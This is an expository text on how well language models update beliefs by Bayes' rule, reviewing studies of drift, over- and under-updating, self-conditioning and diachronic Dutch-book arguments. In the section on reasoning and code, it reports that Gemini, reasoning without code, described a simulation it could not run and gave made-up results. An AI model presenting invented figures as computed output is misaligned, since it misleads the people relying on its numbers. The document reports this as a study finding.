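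The martingale property holds when a system's current credence equals its expected future credence. After one head, the Bayesian's credence in heads is 2/3. The next toss will raise it to 3/4 with probability 2/3 or lower it to 1/2 with probability 1/3, so the expected credence is still 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. A Bayesian who expected the credence to rise on average should already have raised it, and the betting argument in the next section shows how such a predictable shift leads to a loss.

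The martingale property follows from exchangeability but is weaker. For example, a rule for predicting coin flips might start with a 0.5 probability of heads and move a tenth of the way towards each result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. One head takes it to 0.55 and one tail to 0.45, which average 0.5. At every later step, the average of the two possible updates, weighted by the rule's own probabilities, also equals its current estimate. But heads then tails leaves it at 0.495, while tails then heads leaves it at 0.505. The rule therefore passes any martingale test even though it gives recent evidence too much weight.

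### Letting the model continue the tosses

Falck and colleagues tested the martingale property by showing models 50 coin tosses and having them generate 25 or 100 more. If the property holds, the share of heads, averaged over many continuations, should be the same at the end as at the beginning. To allow for chance, the researchers generated continuations from a true Bayesian model in the same way. They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4.

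In the short continuations, most models stayed within the range expected by chance, with GPT-4 the main exception. The long continuations produced more failures. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed when the data were numbers from a bell curve instead of coin tosses. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

These failures would matter to a company that is halfway through a 100-patient trial of a headache drug and uses a model to generate outcomes for the remaining 50 patients. If the model's predictions drift as it generates these outcomes, it will give patient 100 a different chance of recovery from patient 51, even though it has received no new data and nothing known distinguishes the two patients.

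Falck and colleagues acknowledge that the long continuations are a harsh test. A model with a 1% chance of slipping into another pattern at each toss will slip at least once in 63% of 100-toss continuations. They also suggest that training a model to be an assistant may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coins than GPT-3. But the failures in short continuations were enough for them to reject the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian, at least for the models of the time, which answered without reasoning first.

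### How far a credence should move

A model can also update in the right direction but by the wrong amount. The right amount is easiest to calculate with Bayes' theorem in odds form. A credence of 0.6 is odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For the dispatch notice this ratio was 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.67, so the odds on delivery should rise from 1.5 to 4, which is equivalent to the credence of 0.8 found earlier.

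*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) compared models' updates with the likelihood ratios implied by the models' own output probabilities. In one example, the competing claims are that the speaker's favourite author is William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each author with and without the evidence, and to the evidence after each author's name. They did this in separate contexts for 6,460 combinations of claims, evidence and conversation history.

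Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the log likelihood ratio and the change in log odds. It was positive for every model and mostly rose with size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters. But the correlation doesn't measure the size of the updates, so a model whose log odds always changed by a hundredth of the correct amount would still score 1. The slope, which should also be 1, was between 0.30 and 0.48 for the models reported in detail. At a slope of 0.48, evidence that should raise a credence from 50% to 80% raises it only to 66%.

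Imran and colleagues do not explain this under-updating, but they found that the slope was lower when the exact wording of the evidence was improbable. The probability of a particular phrase is a noisy guide to how strongly its meaning supports a claim, and noise in the expected updates flattens the slope even for a model that updates well. The real shortfall is therefore probably smaller than the measured one. All the models were plain text predictors with no training as assistants.

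Current assistants seem to have the opposite problem. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 96,000 biological hypotheses, such as that a given drug reduces a given gene's activity in a given cancer cell line. The model reads up to 16 results from related experiments and states the probability that another experiment, whose result it does not see, supports the hypothesis. The researchers checked whether the frequency of true hypotheses changed as much as the model's odds did. A slope of 1 means the updates were the right size on average, and a lower slope means they were too large.

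For the open model Qwen3-30B without reasoning, the slope was 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large on the logarithmic scale. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both set to high reasoning effort, also overreacted, but less. They ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about three quarters of the time, but their stated probabilities were no more accurate than answering 50% every time. Part of this error came from probabilities that were too low overall. Poor starting credences don't explain the overreaction, however, because the slope compares only cases where those credences were similar.

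Imran and colleagues' finding of under-updating is compatible with Igoe and colleagues' finding of overreaction, because Imran and colleagues judge a model by its own likelihoods and Igoe and colleagues judge it by what turned out to be true. A model could treat a weak experiment as strong evidence and still move less than its own assessment of that evidence requires. Random noise in the likelihoods also makes updates look too small, while noise in the stated probabilities makes them look too large, because some of the movement is then unrelated to the evidence. So neither slope shows how badly a model misjudges any one piece of evidence. But needless movement, whatever its cause, harms anyone who acts on every number the model states.

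### Evidence in a different order

Igoe and colleagues also rearranged a fixed set of results to test for a primacy effect, in which earlier results count for more. They measured changes in decibans, where 10 decibans multiply the odds by ten and 1 deciban multiplies them by about 1.26. The largest primacy effect among the models they had trained was 1.01 decibans, enough to raise a 50% probability to 56%. Having the model write out its reasoning first reduced the effect by about half a deciban.

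Combining evidence caused larger errors. The weight of a supporting result and a refuting result together should equal the sum of their separate weights, but untrained Qwen3 without reasoning missed this sum by 7.54 decibans on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 85%. The weights need to add up only if the two results are independent given whether the hypothesis is true. Results from related experiments may not be, but such dependence seems unlikely to explain an error this large.

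In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families a few points on an unknown curve, asked for its height elsewhere without letting them reason first, and then added points one by one. The models could give different final answers when the same points came in a different order, whereas a conventional statistical method always reached the same final state. The models' confidence also fell before it recovered, and it fell earlier when the most informative points came first.

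Each new point can only rule out curves that were possible before, so Lei and Cooper attribute the dip to the model revising its beliefs and not just to the narrowing set of possible curves. Such a revision can be reasonable, since a Bayesian who was nearly sure of a straight line would also become less confident if the third point was far from it. The final answer also depends on the order of the points, which is better evidence of a fault.

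### What reasoning and code change

Most of these negative results come from models that had to answer immediately. Filbry and colleagues used two sequential games to test how much reasoning improves updating. In the first, based on Twenty Questions, the model asks yes/no questions to identify an animal. No official probabilities exist for whether, say, an otter counts as a pet, so the researchers compared the model's credences with those obtained by applying Bayes' rule to the model's own judgements about single questions. The game therefore tests self-consistency.

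The second game, ProteinWorld, has a correct answer for every update. The researchers invented proteins and gave the model their statistical properties, a prior, and the results of experiments it chose to run. One small example has four equally likely proteins and a single measurement of −1.47. This measurement has a normal probability density of 0.354 for the first protein, 0.012 for the second and almost zero for the other two. The credence in the first protein should therefore be 0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012) = 0.967. Gemma 4 31B answered 0.643 without reasoning and 0.967 with it.

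The full experiments showed the same pattern. Without reasoning, all five models ended both games with credences in the right answer more than 30 percentage points below an ideal Bayesian player's. With reasoning, the three models that offered it came close to the exact credences in the simple version of ProteinWorld, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal player throughout. In Twenty Questions, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. In ProteinWorld, the models generally set up Bayes' rule correctly, and the remaining errors came from arithmetic mistakes or running out of space to reason.

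In the hard version, no formula gives the answer, and a solver has to estimate it by simulating many random cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this on its own. These are its credences after two experiments in one example, next to reference values from a simulation by the researchers:

| Protein | Reference | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
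| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

With reasoning alone, Gemini described a simulation it could not run and reported made-up results. When told not to simulate, it replaced the random quantities with their averages and ruled out two proteins that together had a 42% chance of being right. A credence of exactly zero is especially harmful because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio remain zero. When Gemini could run code, it wrote a correct simulation, and its errors were no larger than random sampling would explain.

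These results make the broad claim that language models cannot update by Bayes' rule out of date. If the prior and the likelihoods are in the context, a current model with reasoning can usually calculate the answer, and with code it can handle problems that have no exact solution. It could also apply the coin formula, which uses the number of heads and ignores their order.

But the games did not test for the drift that Falck and colleagues found when a model generates data directly. Most real evidence also arrives without likelihoods. For example, nobody tells the assistant that a late supplier sends a dispatch notice by Wednesday 30% of the time. The biological benchmark requires models to judge likelihoods themselves, and even those with high reasoning effort overreacted. So with reasoning, models can largely do the calculation, but they still have difficulty judging how strong the evidence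 is.

### A model's own output as evidence

Reasoning adds text to the context, and the model processes this text along with everything else there. Suppose that people write "the supplier will be late" in 80% of cases where it is true and 20% of cases where it is false. A model with 50% credence in a delay should raise it to 80% when a colleague writes this sentence. If the model happens to write the sentence itself while reasoning, this provides no new evidence about the supplier. But if the sentence has the same effect as a colleague's, the model's credence rises to 80% anyway, and a second such sentence raises it to 94%. Ortega and colleagues described this problem in 2021 as self-delusion in sequence models.

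The martingale property does not prevent this. At 50%, the model is as likely to write "on time" and drop to 20% as it is to write "late" and rise to 80%, so its average credence stays the same. Similarly, someone who has seen one real coin toss and mistakes a thousand imagined tosses for real ones will become almost certain of a particular bias, though nobody could predict which one. Statisticians use this effect deliberately by running many imagined continuations and treating the spread of their end points as a measure of uncertainty, but it is a mistake to run only one continuation and believe it.

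Reading its own output can still help a model. When Gemma calculates a density of 0.354 and uses it in the next line, the number is useful because it came from a calculation. Gemini's simulation results looked like the same kind of number in the context, but Gemini had invented them without doing any calculation.

Lei and Cooper's curve task shows that conditioning on earlier output can make a model's answers more coherent but less faithful to the observed data. This happened when the model predicted all the points on a curve in one response, where each answer could depend on the previous ones, instead of predicting each point in a separate query. Warning the model that the data did not determine the curve made the separate predictions suitably more varied, but had much less effect on the joint ones.

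In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly within one context. The output probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. They suggest that the list of past answers comes to summarize the model's uncertainty, since a confident model produces a run of identical answers and an unsure one produces a mixture. The drift was much smaller when they started the list with "seed" answers sampled by asking the question in the normal way.

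Kim and colleagues interpret the settled probabilities as the model's true belief, which it reaches only after a warm-up. Their accuracy figures for Llama make this hard to accept for the version without seeds:

| Question set | Asked once | Repeated answers, no seeds | Repeated answers, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 78.0% | 50.0% | 78.0% |
| AI2-ARC | 80.5% | 62.6% | 80.7% |
| TinyMMLU | 61.2% | 46.0% | 61.2% |

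If the settled probabilities were the actual belief, that belief would be much less accurate than the model's first answer suggests. The unusual instruction to keep answering may have caused some of the loss in accuracy, but a belief can settle at a less accurate value than it started with.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, examined ordinary written reasoning. Another model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning step by step and rated between 0 and 1 how strongly it favoured a given answer. The researchers then fitted a line to the changes:

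change in belief = *M* × prior belief + constant + error

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score. A Bayesian's slope should be zero, because the current belief should not predict which way it will move. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise further, or low ones to fall further, a pattern He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

They tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on forecasting questions, debates about values from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether to accept scientific papers. With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for values. A score of 0.103 means that a belief of 0.9 gains about four percentage points more per step than a belief of 0.5. Telling the models to think critically made almost no difference overall. When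 two copies of a model debated a forecasting question from opposite sides, no score differed significantly from zero.

Entrenchment is only one possible explanation for these scores. A model will also have a positive score if it starts too cautiously, at 60% when its knowledge justifies 80% and at 40% when it justifies 20%, and then reasons well. Higher scores went with worse forecasts, which fits this explanation less well, but that is a correlation across different set-ups, many of which did little better than guessing. Errors by the judging model don't explain the positive scores. If the judge rates the opening belief too high by mistake, the next change will look too low, so random errors of this kind push the score down.

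A model's beliefs can also shift when it reads other people's arguments. A later section covers this as a means of exploitation, along with the related problem of a session reading conclusions stored by an earlier one.

### Training models to update better

Kim and colleagues tried to remove the early drift by training. For each question, they pushed the model's probabilities for an early answer towards its probabilities for a later one, up to six answers ahead, while holding the later probabilities fixed. This self-consistency loss can be computed without knowing the correct answers. It greatly reduced the drift in both models, and Llama's accuracy with five seeds stayed within about a percentage point of its accuracy when asked once.

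The effect on calibration was less even. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. With training and five seeds, it was 0.067 on CommonsenseQA, compared with 0.107 for the original model asked once, and it also fell on the other two question sets. But with one seed it rose from 0.125 to 0.194 on AI2-ARC, and on TinyMMLU five seeds did better without training than with it. Since the training target is the model's own later answer, its earlier and later answers can agree more without either becoming more accurate.

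Igoe and colleagues instead trained Qwen3 on the outcomes of experiments, with a reward of 1 − (*p* − θ)², where *p* is the stated probability and θ is 1 if the hypothesis was supported and 0 if it wasn't. This is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the highest expected reward by stating the true probability. If 70% of hypotheses with similar evidence are true, always answering 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while always answering 1 earns 0.70.

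The training raised the slope for the size of updates from 0.13 to 0.89 in the version that answers without reasoning. The ideal slope is 1, and this was the only model whose margin of error included it. The training also cut the error in combining two results from 7.54 decibans to less than 1. Another version, which outputs a number directly instead of writing one, had the most accurate forecasts but a slope of 0.41, so a model can forecast well without updating by the right amount.

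The benefits carried over only partly to new fields. When the researchers trained this direct-output version on two of the three biological fields and tested it on the third, it kept between 26% and 70% of its full performance. It still gave suitable probabilities overall but was worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones. Igoe and colleagues point out that even the overall probabilities may look better than they should, because half the hypotheses were true in every field.

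A third approach is to train a model to imitate an ideal Bayesian. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied models that other researchers had trained to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user prefers, so it can gradually infer how much the user cares about price, duration, departure time and stops. One version of Gemma 2 9B had learned from the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, including the wrong ones, and another from the user's true choices.

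The version trained on the ideal Bayesian assistant's recommendations agreed with that assistant in 84% of cases, compared with 69% for the version trained on true choices. The original model agreed in about a third of cases, which is chance level. The gap between the trained versions is probably because the true choice often depends on preferences that earlier rounds have not revealed, while the Bayesian assistant's recommendation depends only on what the evidence supports. Changing the order of the first four rounds did not significantly affect either trained version.

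Tsvilodub and colleagues also used simple statistical tools to recover the ideal assistant's beliefs about the user from the models' middle-layer activations. The recovery was more accurate for the version trained on the Bayesian's recommendations. Transplanting that version's internal beliefs into the other version made the other's recommendations more Bayesian, but still less so than those of the Bayesian-trained version, so the training must have improved both the beliefs and their use. All these tests used the same flight task as the training, and a model that has learned to infer a traveller's preferences may be no better at judging what a dispatch notice implies about a delivery.

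## The Dutch book against an incoherent updating rule

Andrews and Sarkar looked for Dutch books made up of bets placed at one time, as did Filbry and colleagues. A diachronic Dutch book combines bets placed before and after an update, so it can work against a system whose credences are coherent at every moment. It exploits a fault in how the earlier credences relate to the later ones.

The philosopher David Lewis wrote up the argument in 1972 as a handout for a course. In *Why conditionalize* (2010) he recalls that he thought it was already well known but couldn't find it in print. With his permission, Paul Teller presented it in a 1973 article.

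### Three trades around one update

Suppose the assistant's credence in delivery by Friday is 0.60 on Monday. A report on the supplier is due on Wednesday, and the assistant considers a good report and a bad one equally likely. Its credence in delivery will be 0.70 after a good report and 0.30 after a bad one. The average of these is 0.50, which is 0.10 below Monday's credence, so the martingale property fails.

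*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) sets out the Dutch book as three trades, each at the price the agent considers fair at the time. On Monday the assistant buys a ticket that pays 1 euro if the brackets arrive on time. It also sells the bookmaker a contract that will pay, on Wednesday, the assistant's price for such a ticket that day. The contract will pay 70 or 30 cents with equal probability, so its fair price is 50 cents. On Wednesday the assistant sells the ticket back to the bookmaker at its new price.

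| Trade or payment, in cents | Good report | Bad report |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: buys the ticket | −60 | −60 |
| Monday: sells the contract on Wednesday's price | +50 | +50 |
| Wednesday: pays out on the contract | −70 | −30 |
| Wednesday: sells the ticket | +70 | +30 |
| Total | −10 | −10 |

By Wednesday the manufacturer has lost 10 cents, whether or not the brackets arrive. If the average future credence had been above 0.60, the bookmaker would have made the same three trades with a ticket on failure. The loss per ticket always equals the gap between the present credence and the expected future credence.

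The loss doesn't show which credence is at fault. Monday's 0.60 could be too high, or the assistant could overreact to bad reports.

### Bets on the evidence

The contract on Wednesday's price is strange to trade because the assistant has to price its own future answer. *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments* (Skyrms, 1993) gives a version of the Dutch book that needs only bets on the evidence and the outcome.

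In the dispatch notice example, Monday's credence in a notice was 0.60, and conditionalization required a credence of 0.80 in delivery once one arrived. Suppose the assistant moves only to 0.70. The bookmaker sells it three bets on Monday:

- 1 euro if the notice arrives and the brackets come on time, for 48 cents
- 80 cents if no notice arrives, for 32 cents
- 10 cents if the notice arrives, for 6 cents

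The assistant pays 86 cents in total. If no notice arrives, it gets 80 cents back and loses 6. If the notice arrives, the third bet pays 10 cents, and the first is now an ordinary bet on delivery, which the bookmaker buys back at the assistant's new price of 70 cents. The assistant again gets 80 cents back and loses 6. In general, the loss is the gap between the two credences (0.10) times the credence in the evidence (0.60).

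These bets also exploit some rules that the three trades on delivery would not. Suppose the assistant would move to 0.70 with a notice and 0.45 without one, although conditionalization requires 0.80 and 0.30. Its credence in delivery still has the martingale property, since the average is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.60. Its credence in "notice and delivery" does not, because it is 0.48 on Monday but its expected value on Wednesday is 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.42. The difference is the same 6 cents.

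In the example with the supplier report, bets of this kind would again cost the assistant 10 cents. If Monday's credences are coherent, the credences in delivery given a good report and given a bad one must average 0.60. For instance, they could be 0.80 and 0.40, while the rule gives 0.70 and 0.30. The bookmaker can then make 5 cents from each 0.10 gap without predicting what the assistant will say on Wednesday.

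An agent that conditionalizes is safe from a diachronic Dutch book if its credences on the first day are coherent. Skyrms points out that a bettor who can win something from such an agent by betting on both days can win the same by betting only on the first. A diachronic Dutch book would then amount to an ordinary one, which de Finetti's theorem rules out for coherent credences.

### How much the bookmaker can take

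The size of the loss, like arbitrage profit, means little without a limit on the stakes. Reason and colleagues limit the stakes with a rule of bounded liability, which requires the agent to always have enough money to cover the largest possible payouts on everything it has sold, without counting on anything it has bought.

Suppose the manufacturer starts with wealth 1 and the three trades involve *α* tickets. After Monday's trades it has 1 − 0.10*α*. It has also sold contracts on Wednesday's price, which could cost up to *α* because no ticket is worth more than 1 euro. The rule therefore requires 1 − 0.10*α* ≥ *α*, so *α* can be at most 1/1.10, or about 0.909. The loss at this stake is 0.10 × 0.909 ≈ 0.091, so a manufacturer with 1,000 euros would lose about 91 euros.

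In general, let *D* be the total variation distance between the agent's present predictions and its expected future predictions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. In the example, *D* is 0.10. The same calculation gives a sure loss of *D* / (1 + *D*).

Reason and colleagues also prove that no other set of bets can do better. Let *f* be the combined payoff from all the bets on the outcome that the agent made before the update, and let *L* be the sure loss. Because every trade is fair when it is made, the agent's final wealth, averaged over its own predictions of the evidence and the outcome, is

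1 − (average of *f* under present predictions) + (average of *f* under expected future predictions)

The agent's final wealth is at most 1 − *L* in every outcome, so *L* can't exceed the difference between the two averages of *f*. That difference is at most *D* times the range of *f* (its highest value minus its lowest). The range is at most 1 − *L*, because bounded liability requires the agent to be able to cover what it has sold, and its final wealth is at most 1 − *L*. Therefore *L* ≤ *D*(1 − *L*), which rearranges to *L* ≤ *D* / (1 + *D*).

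Since *D* is at most 1, a single update cannot cost an agent more than half its wealth, but repeated updates can. A manufacturer that loses 9.1% of its remaining money on each of ten unrelated deliveries ends up with about 39% of what it started with.

### How much of an update is predictable

Total variation distance is hard to estimate from a limited number of updates, so Reason and colleagues use a different measure for their experiments, the incoherence ratio. They draw imaginary new data from the system's own predictions, let the system update on it, record the new prediction, and repeat this many times. Real data would be unsuitable because a system that predicts the data badly would look incoherent even if it updated correctly. The ratio is

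Ψ = (average change in the prediction)² / average squared deviation from that average change

For predictions with more than one number, squared distances replace the squares. In the supplier example, the credence changes by +0.10 or −0.30, so the average change is −0.10 and each change deviates from it by 0.20. This gives Ψ = 0.10² / 0.20² = 0.25. Ψ / (1 + Ψ), here 0.2, is the share of the expected squared change that was predictable in advance. The rest is a response to the report. Ψ is zero for a coherent system and infinite for one that always shifts by the same amount, whatever the data.

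The ratio doesn't measure the bookmaker's profit. If the assistant moved from 0.60 to either 0.51 or 0.49, the sure loss would still be 9.1%, but the ratio would be 100. Random noise in the updates lowers the ratio without reducing the loss, which would matter for any system that samples its answers. Reason and colleagues suggest running two updates on the same imaginary data to separate the noise from the response to the data.

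They tested statistical and machine learning methods, and no language models. These are some of their results on three datasets where the task was to predict a number:

| Method | How it updates | Median incoherence ratio | Median accuracy rank among ten methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Conditions exactly on the new data | 0.000 | 3.5 |
| Kernel ridge regression | Refits a curve | 0.013 | 8 |
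| TabPFN, default settings | Adds the data to its context | 0.118 | 1 |
| Nearest neighbours | Searches the enlarged dataset | 0.470 | 10 |
| BART | Reruns a random fitting procedure | 0.710 | 7 |
| CatBoost | Refits a set of decision trees | 0.900 | 7 |

TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data, was the most accurate of the ten but far from the most coherent. Like a language model, it updates on new data placed in its context. BART, which averages many decision trees, had a high ratio largely because its fitting procedure is random and a single run explores too few possibilities. Rerunning it with no new data moved its predictions, on average, at least as much as an update did.

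These results can't show how high a language model's ratio would be. The direct evidence on language models still comes from tests of the martingale property, such as those by Falck and colleagues.

### When incoherence changes a decision

An incoherent system can still make the same choices as a coherent one. Reason and colleagues call a system action coherent for a given decision if replacing its present prediction with its expected future prediction throughout the calculation doesn't change its choice.

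Suppose the manufacturer can afford only one of two reports and wants the one that will remove more uncertainty about the delivery. Entropy is a standard measure of uncertainty. For a credence *p*, it is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*), which is 1 bit at a credence of 0.5 and falls to 0 as the credence approaches 0 or 1. Each report is equally likely to be good or bad.

| Report | Credence after a good or bad report | Expected entropy afterwards | Reduction from the present credence | Reduction from the expected future credence |
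|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 or 0.30 | 0.881 | 0.090 | 0.119 |
| B | 0.78 or 0.42 | 0.871 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The assistant would choose report B if it started from its present credence of 0.60, which has an entropy of 0.971, but report A if it started from its expected future credence, which is 0.50 for report A and 0.60 for report B. It is therefore not action coherent for this decision. If both reports had lowered the expected credence to 0.50, the two calculations would have ranked the reports the same way, but a bookmaker could still have taken 9.1% of the manufacturer's wealth.

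Either calculation could be the better one, since either credence could be closer to the truth. In one experiment, Reason and colleagues had eight approximate models choose which data to acquire in 1,000 artificial classification problems. The two calculations led to different choices in 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model. The calculation based on the present prediction did worse on average but made the better choice in 37% to 49% of the disagreements.

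Models with higher incoherence ratios tended to have more distorted estimates of how useful the data would be, with an average rank correlation of 0.73. But the ratio had almost no correlation with the loss from each disagreement, which depended more on the model's accuracy. A small transformer and a neural network trained with Bayes by backprop had about the same ratio, yet disagreements were more than three times as frequent for the second, and each caused over eight times as much loss. A high ratio is therefore a reason to check a system's decisions, but the quality of those decisions still has to be measured separately.

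### Whether a language model meets the premises

The betting argument assumes that the agent has a fixed updating rule, that the bookmaker knows this rule, that the agent will trade at any price it considers fair, and that one party bears all the losses. A language model meets some of these conditions better than a person does.

Skyrms defines an updating rule as a function from possible observations to new prices, and stresses that the theorem doesn't require anyone to have one. If someone waits until Wednesday to decide what to make of the report, the bookmaker has no rule to plan around on Monday. A language model always has a rule, because its weights and sampling settings fix the probability of every answer to a given text. Random answers don't protect it from the bookmaker, because the contract pays whatever price the assistant names on Wednesday, and the bookmaker buys the ticket at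 that same price. The premise that the rule is fixed fails if the provider replaces the model on Tuesday with one that updates differently.

The three trades can fail because of the contract on Wednesday's price. Its fair price is 50 cents if the assistant knows how it will react to each report, but Monday's session has no access to Wednesday's. It might quote 60 cents on the assumption that its opinion won't change on average. The first two trades would then cancel out and the bookmaker would make nothing. Reason and colleagues avoid this by computing the fair price from the system's own predictions and updates rather than asking for it. A bookmaker who has to accept quoted prices would do better to bet on the report and the delivery. The assistant would still have to price combinations such as "good report and delivery", and if those prices are incoherent, the bookmaker can make an ordinary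 Dutch book on Monday.

A bookmaker can't learn the assistant's updating rule by watching one thread. *The diachronic Bayesian* (2023) proves that any sequence of forecasts and outcomes could, with positive probability, have come from a coherent forecaster who was learning new information along the way. A drop from 0.60 to 0.30 may be the right response to a bad report. To find the fault, the bookmaker must also know, before the betting starts, what the assistant would have said after a good report.

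A bookmaker usually can't learn a person's updating rule in advance, but a language model can be copied. The bookmaker can give every copy Monday's context, add a good report for some and a bad report for others, and average the answers for each report. If answers to the same text have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, averaging 100 copies gives a standard error of 1 point. The copies need the same weights and the same text, including the operator's instructions and any notes from memory. A bookmaker who has to guess at these may estimate the rule badly and lose money.

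The bookmaker must also know what evidence could arrive. Gallow points out in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that the theorems assume the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another. For example, if the assistant might learn that a notice has arrived, it can't also be possible for it to learn only that the supplier has sent an email, since both could be true. Without this assumption, an agent can fail to conditionalize and still be safe from a Dutch book. Complete contexts satisfy the assumption, because a model run can't have two different texts as its whole input. But a report could be worded in countless ways, too many to price a bet on each. A real bookmaker would have to group them into "good" and "bad", and the assistant's price could vary within a group.

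A firm can protect itself here by demanding a profit on each trade, as it can against bets placed at a single time. If the manufacturer insisted on 4 cents of profit on each of the three trades, the bookmaker would pay out 12 cents to make 10. If it demanded only 1 cent on each, the bookmaker would still make 7. Skyrms uses the same point to answer the objection that people needn't accept bets that are merely fair, since the bookmaker can always add a small premium. Erratic betting, which Pal and colleagues found in models from 2025, might also defeat the bookmaker's plan, but it would be an expensive way to protect the firm.

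Whether the premise about losses holds depends on whom the sessions trade for, not on the model. If the Monday and Wednesday sessions both trade for the manufacturer, it loses 10 cents, even if the model is stateless and neither session has a record of the other. If Wednesday's session trades for another company, the manufacturer keeps the ticket and no longer faces a sure loss. After a good report, it gains 20 cents if the brackets arrive and loses 80 if they don't. The two companies together still lose 10 cents, much like the married couple in David Christensen's example, which a later section discusses.

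### Reflection

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen applied the same betting argument to beliefs about one's own future beliefs. His principle of Reflection requires that

P_now(A, given that my later credence in A will be *r*) = *r*

If the assistant supposes on Monday that its Wednesday credence in delivery will be 0.70, its Monday credence in delivery under that supposition should also be 0.70. Its present credence should therefore equal its expected future credence, which is roughly how Briggs states the principle in *Distorted Reflection*.

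The argument treats the future credence as the evidence. Suppose that on Monday the assistant has a credence of 0.80 in delivery, given that its credence on Wednesday will be 0.70. The bookmaker sells it the three bets from the dispatch notice example, replacing "the notice arrives" with "the assistant's credence is 0.70 on Wednesday". If that condition is met, the bookmaker buys the delivery ticket back for 70 cents. The assistant loses whether or not the condition is met. Only an agent that satisfies Reflection can avoid every such book.

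But many philosophers think Reflection can't be a general requirement of rationality. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, considers someone who might become sure, after ten drinks, that they can drive safely. Reflection requires this person to be sure now that the later opinion would be correct. Van Fraassen (1995) acknowledges that most of the critics' examples resemble the story of Ulysses, who knew that the Sirens' song would impair his judgement. He defends a more general version of the principle without relying on Dutch books. Forgetting, which a later section covers, produces further counterexamples.

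In the drinking example a bookmaker could make a sure profit, but the sober person does nothing wrong by distrusting the drunk one. Briggs explains that this also threatens the argument for conditionalization, because it infers irrationality from the same kind of loss as the argument for Reflection. Briggs proposes a "suppositional test" to separate the two. By this test, the book against violating conditionalization reveals incoherence, but the book against violating Reflection doesn't. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* objects that the test is too strict and counts some cases of reasonable self-doubt as incoherent. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* counts only losses that would occur under any interpretation of the claims involved, as in logic. On that reading, the argument for coherence at one time works, the argument for Reflection fails, and the argument for conditionalization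 remains an open question.

Michael Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), traces the difference to an assumption that agents know their own credences infallibly. Without that assumption, violating Reflection alone no longer leads to a sure loss, but violating conditionalization still does. Van Fraassen responds to Rescorla in *Reflection and conditionalization* (2023).

The distinction is useful for language models, whose later answers are often unreliable. The assistants that Igoe and colleagues tested overreacted to evidence. If the manufacturer knows that its assistant overreacts to bad reports, it shouldn't lower Monday's 0.60 to 0.50 just because copies of the assistant give 0.50 on average after reading a report. That would remove the incoherence by carrying Wednesday's error into Monday's answer. Correcting the assistant's reaction to bad reports makes more sense.

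### Seeing the Dutch book coming

Isaac Levi and Maher object that an agent who knows its own updating rule can refuse the first bets. In the dispatch notice example, the assistant can work out on Monday that it will sell the ticket back too cheaply if a notice arrives, so buying the three bets would cost it 6 cents for certain. If it declines them, it loses nothing.

Skyrms replies that even if the assistant declines on Monday, the bookmaker can come back on Wednesday if a notice arrives and offer 70 cents for a ticket on delivery. The assistant will accept because it then considers this a fair price. By Monday's credences, the ticket is worth 80 cents after a notice, so declining on Monday has an expected cost of 0.60 × 10 = 6 cents, the same as accepting.

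If the assistant refuses, its loss is no longer certain, because it would gain 70 cents if the notice arrived and the brackets didn't. But the bookmaker can still get it to choose the certain loss by paying it a premium of 1 cent on every trade. Accepting then costs the assistant 2 cents if a notice arrives, when it collects four premiums, and 3 cents if no notice arrives, when it collects three. Refusing has an expected cost of 5.4 cents, so the assistant expects to do better by accepting bets that it knows will lose money.

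The bookmaker also has a reason to go through with the Wednesday trade. If the bookmaker started with the same credences as the assistant and conditionalizes, the ticket is worth 80 cents to the bookmaker after a notice, so buying it for 70 cents is attractive whatever happened on Monday.

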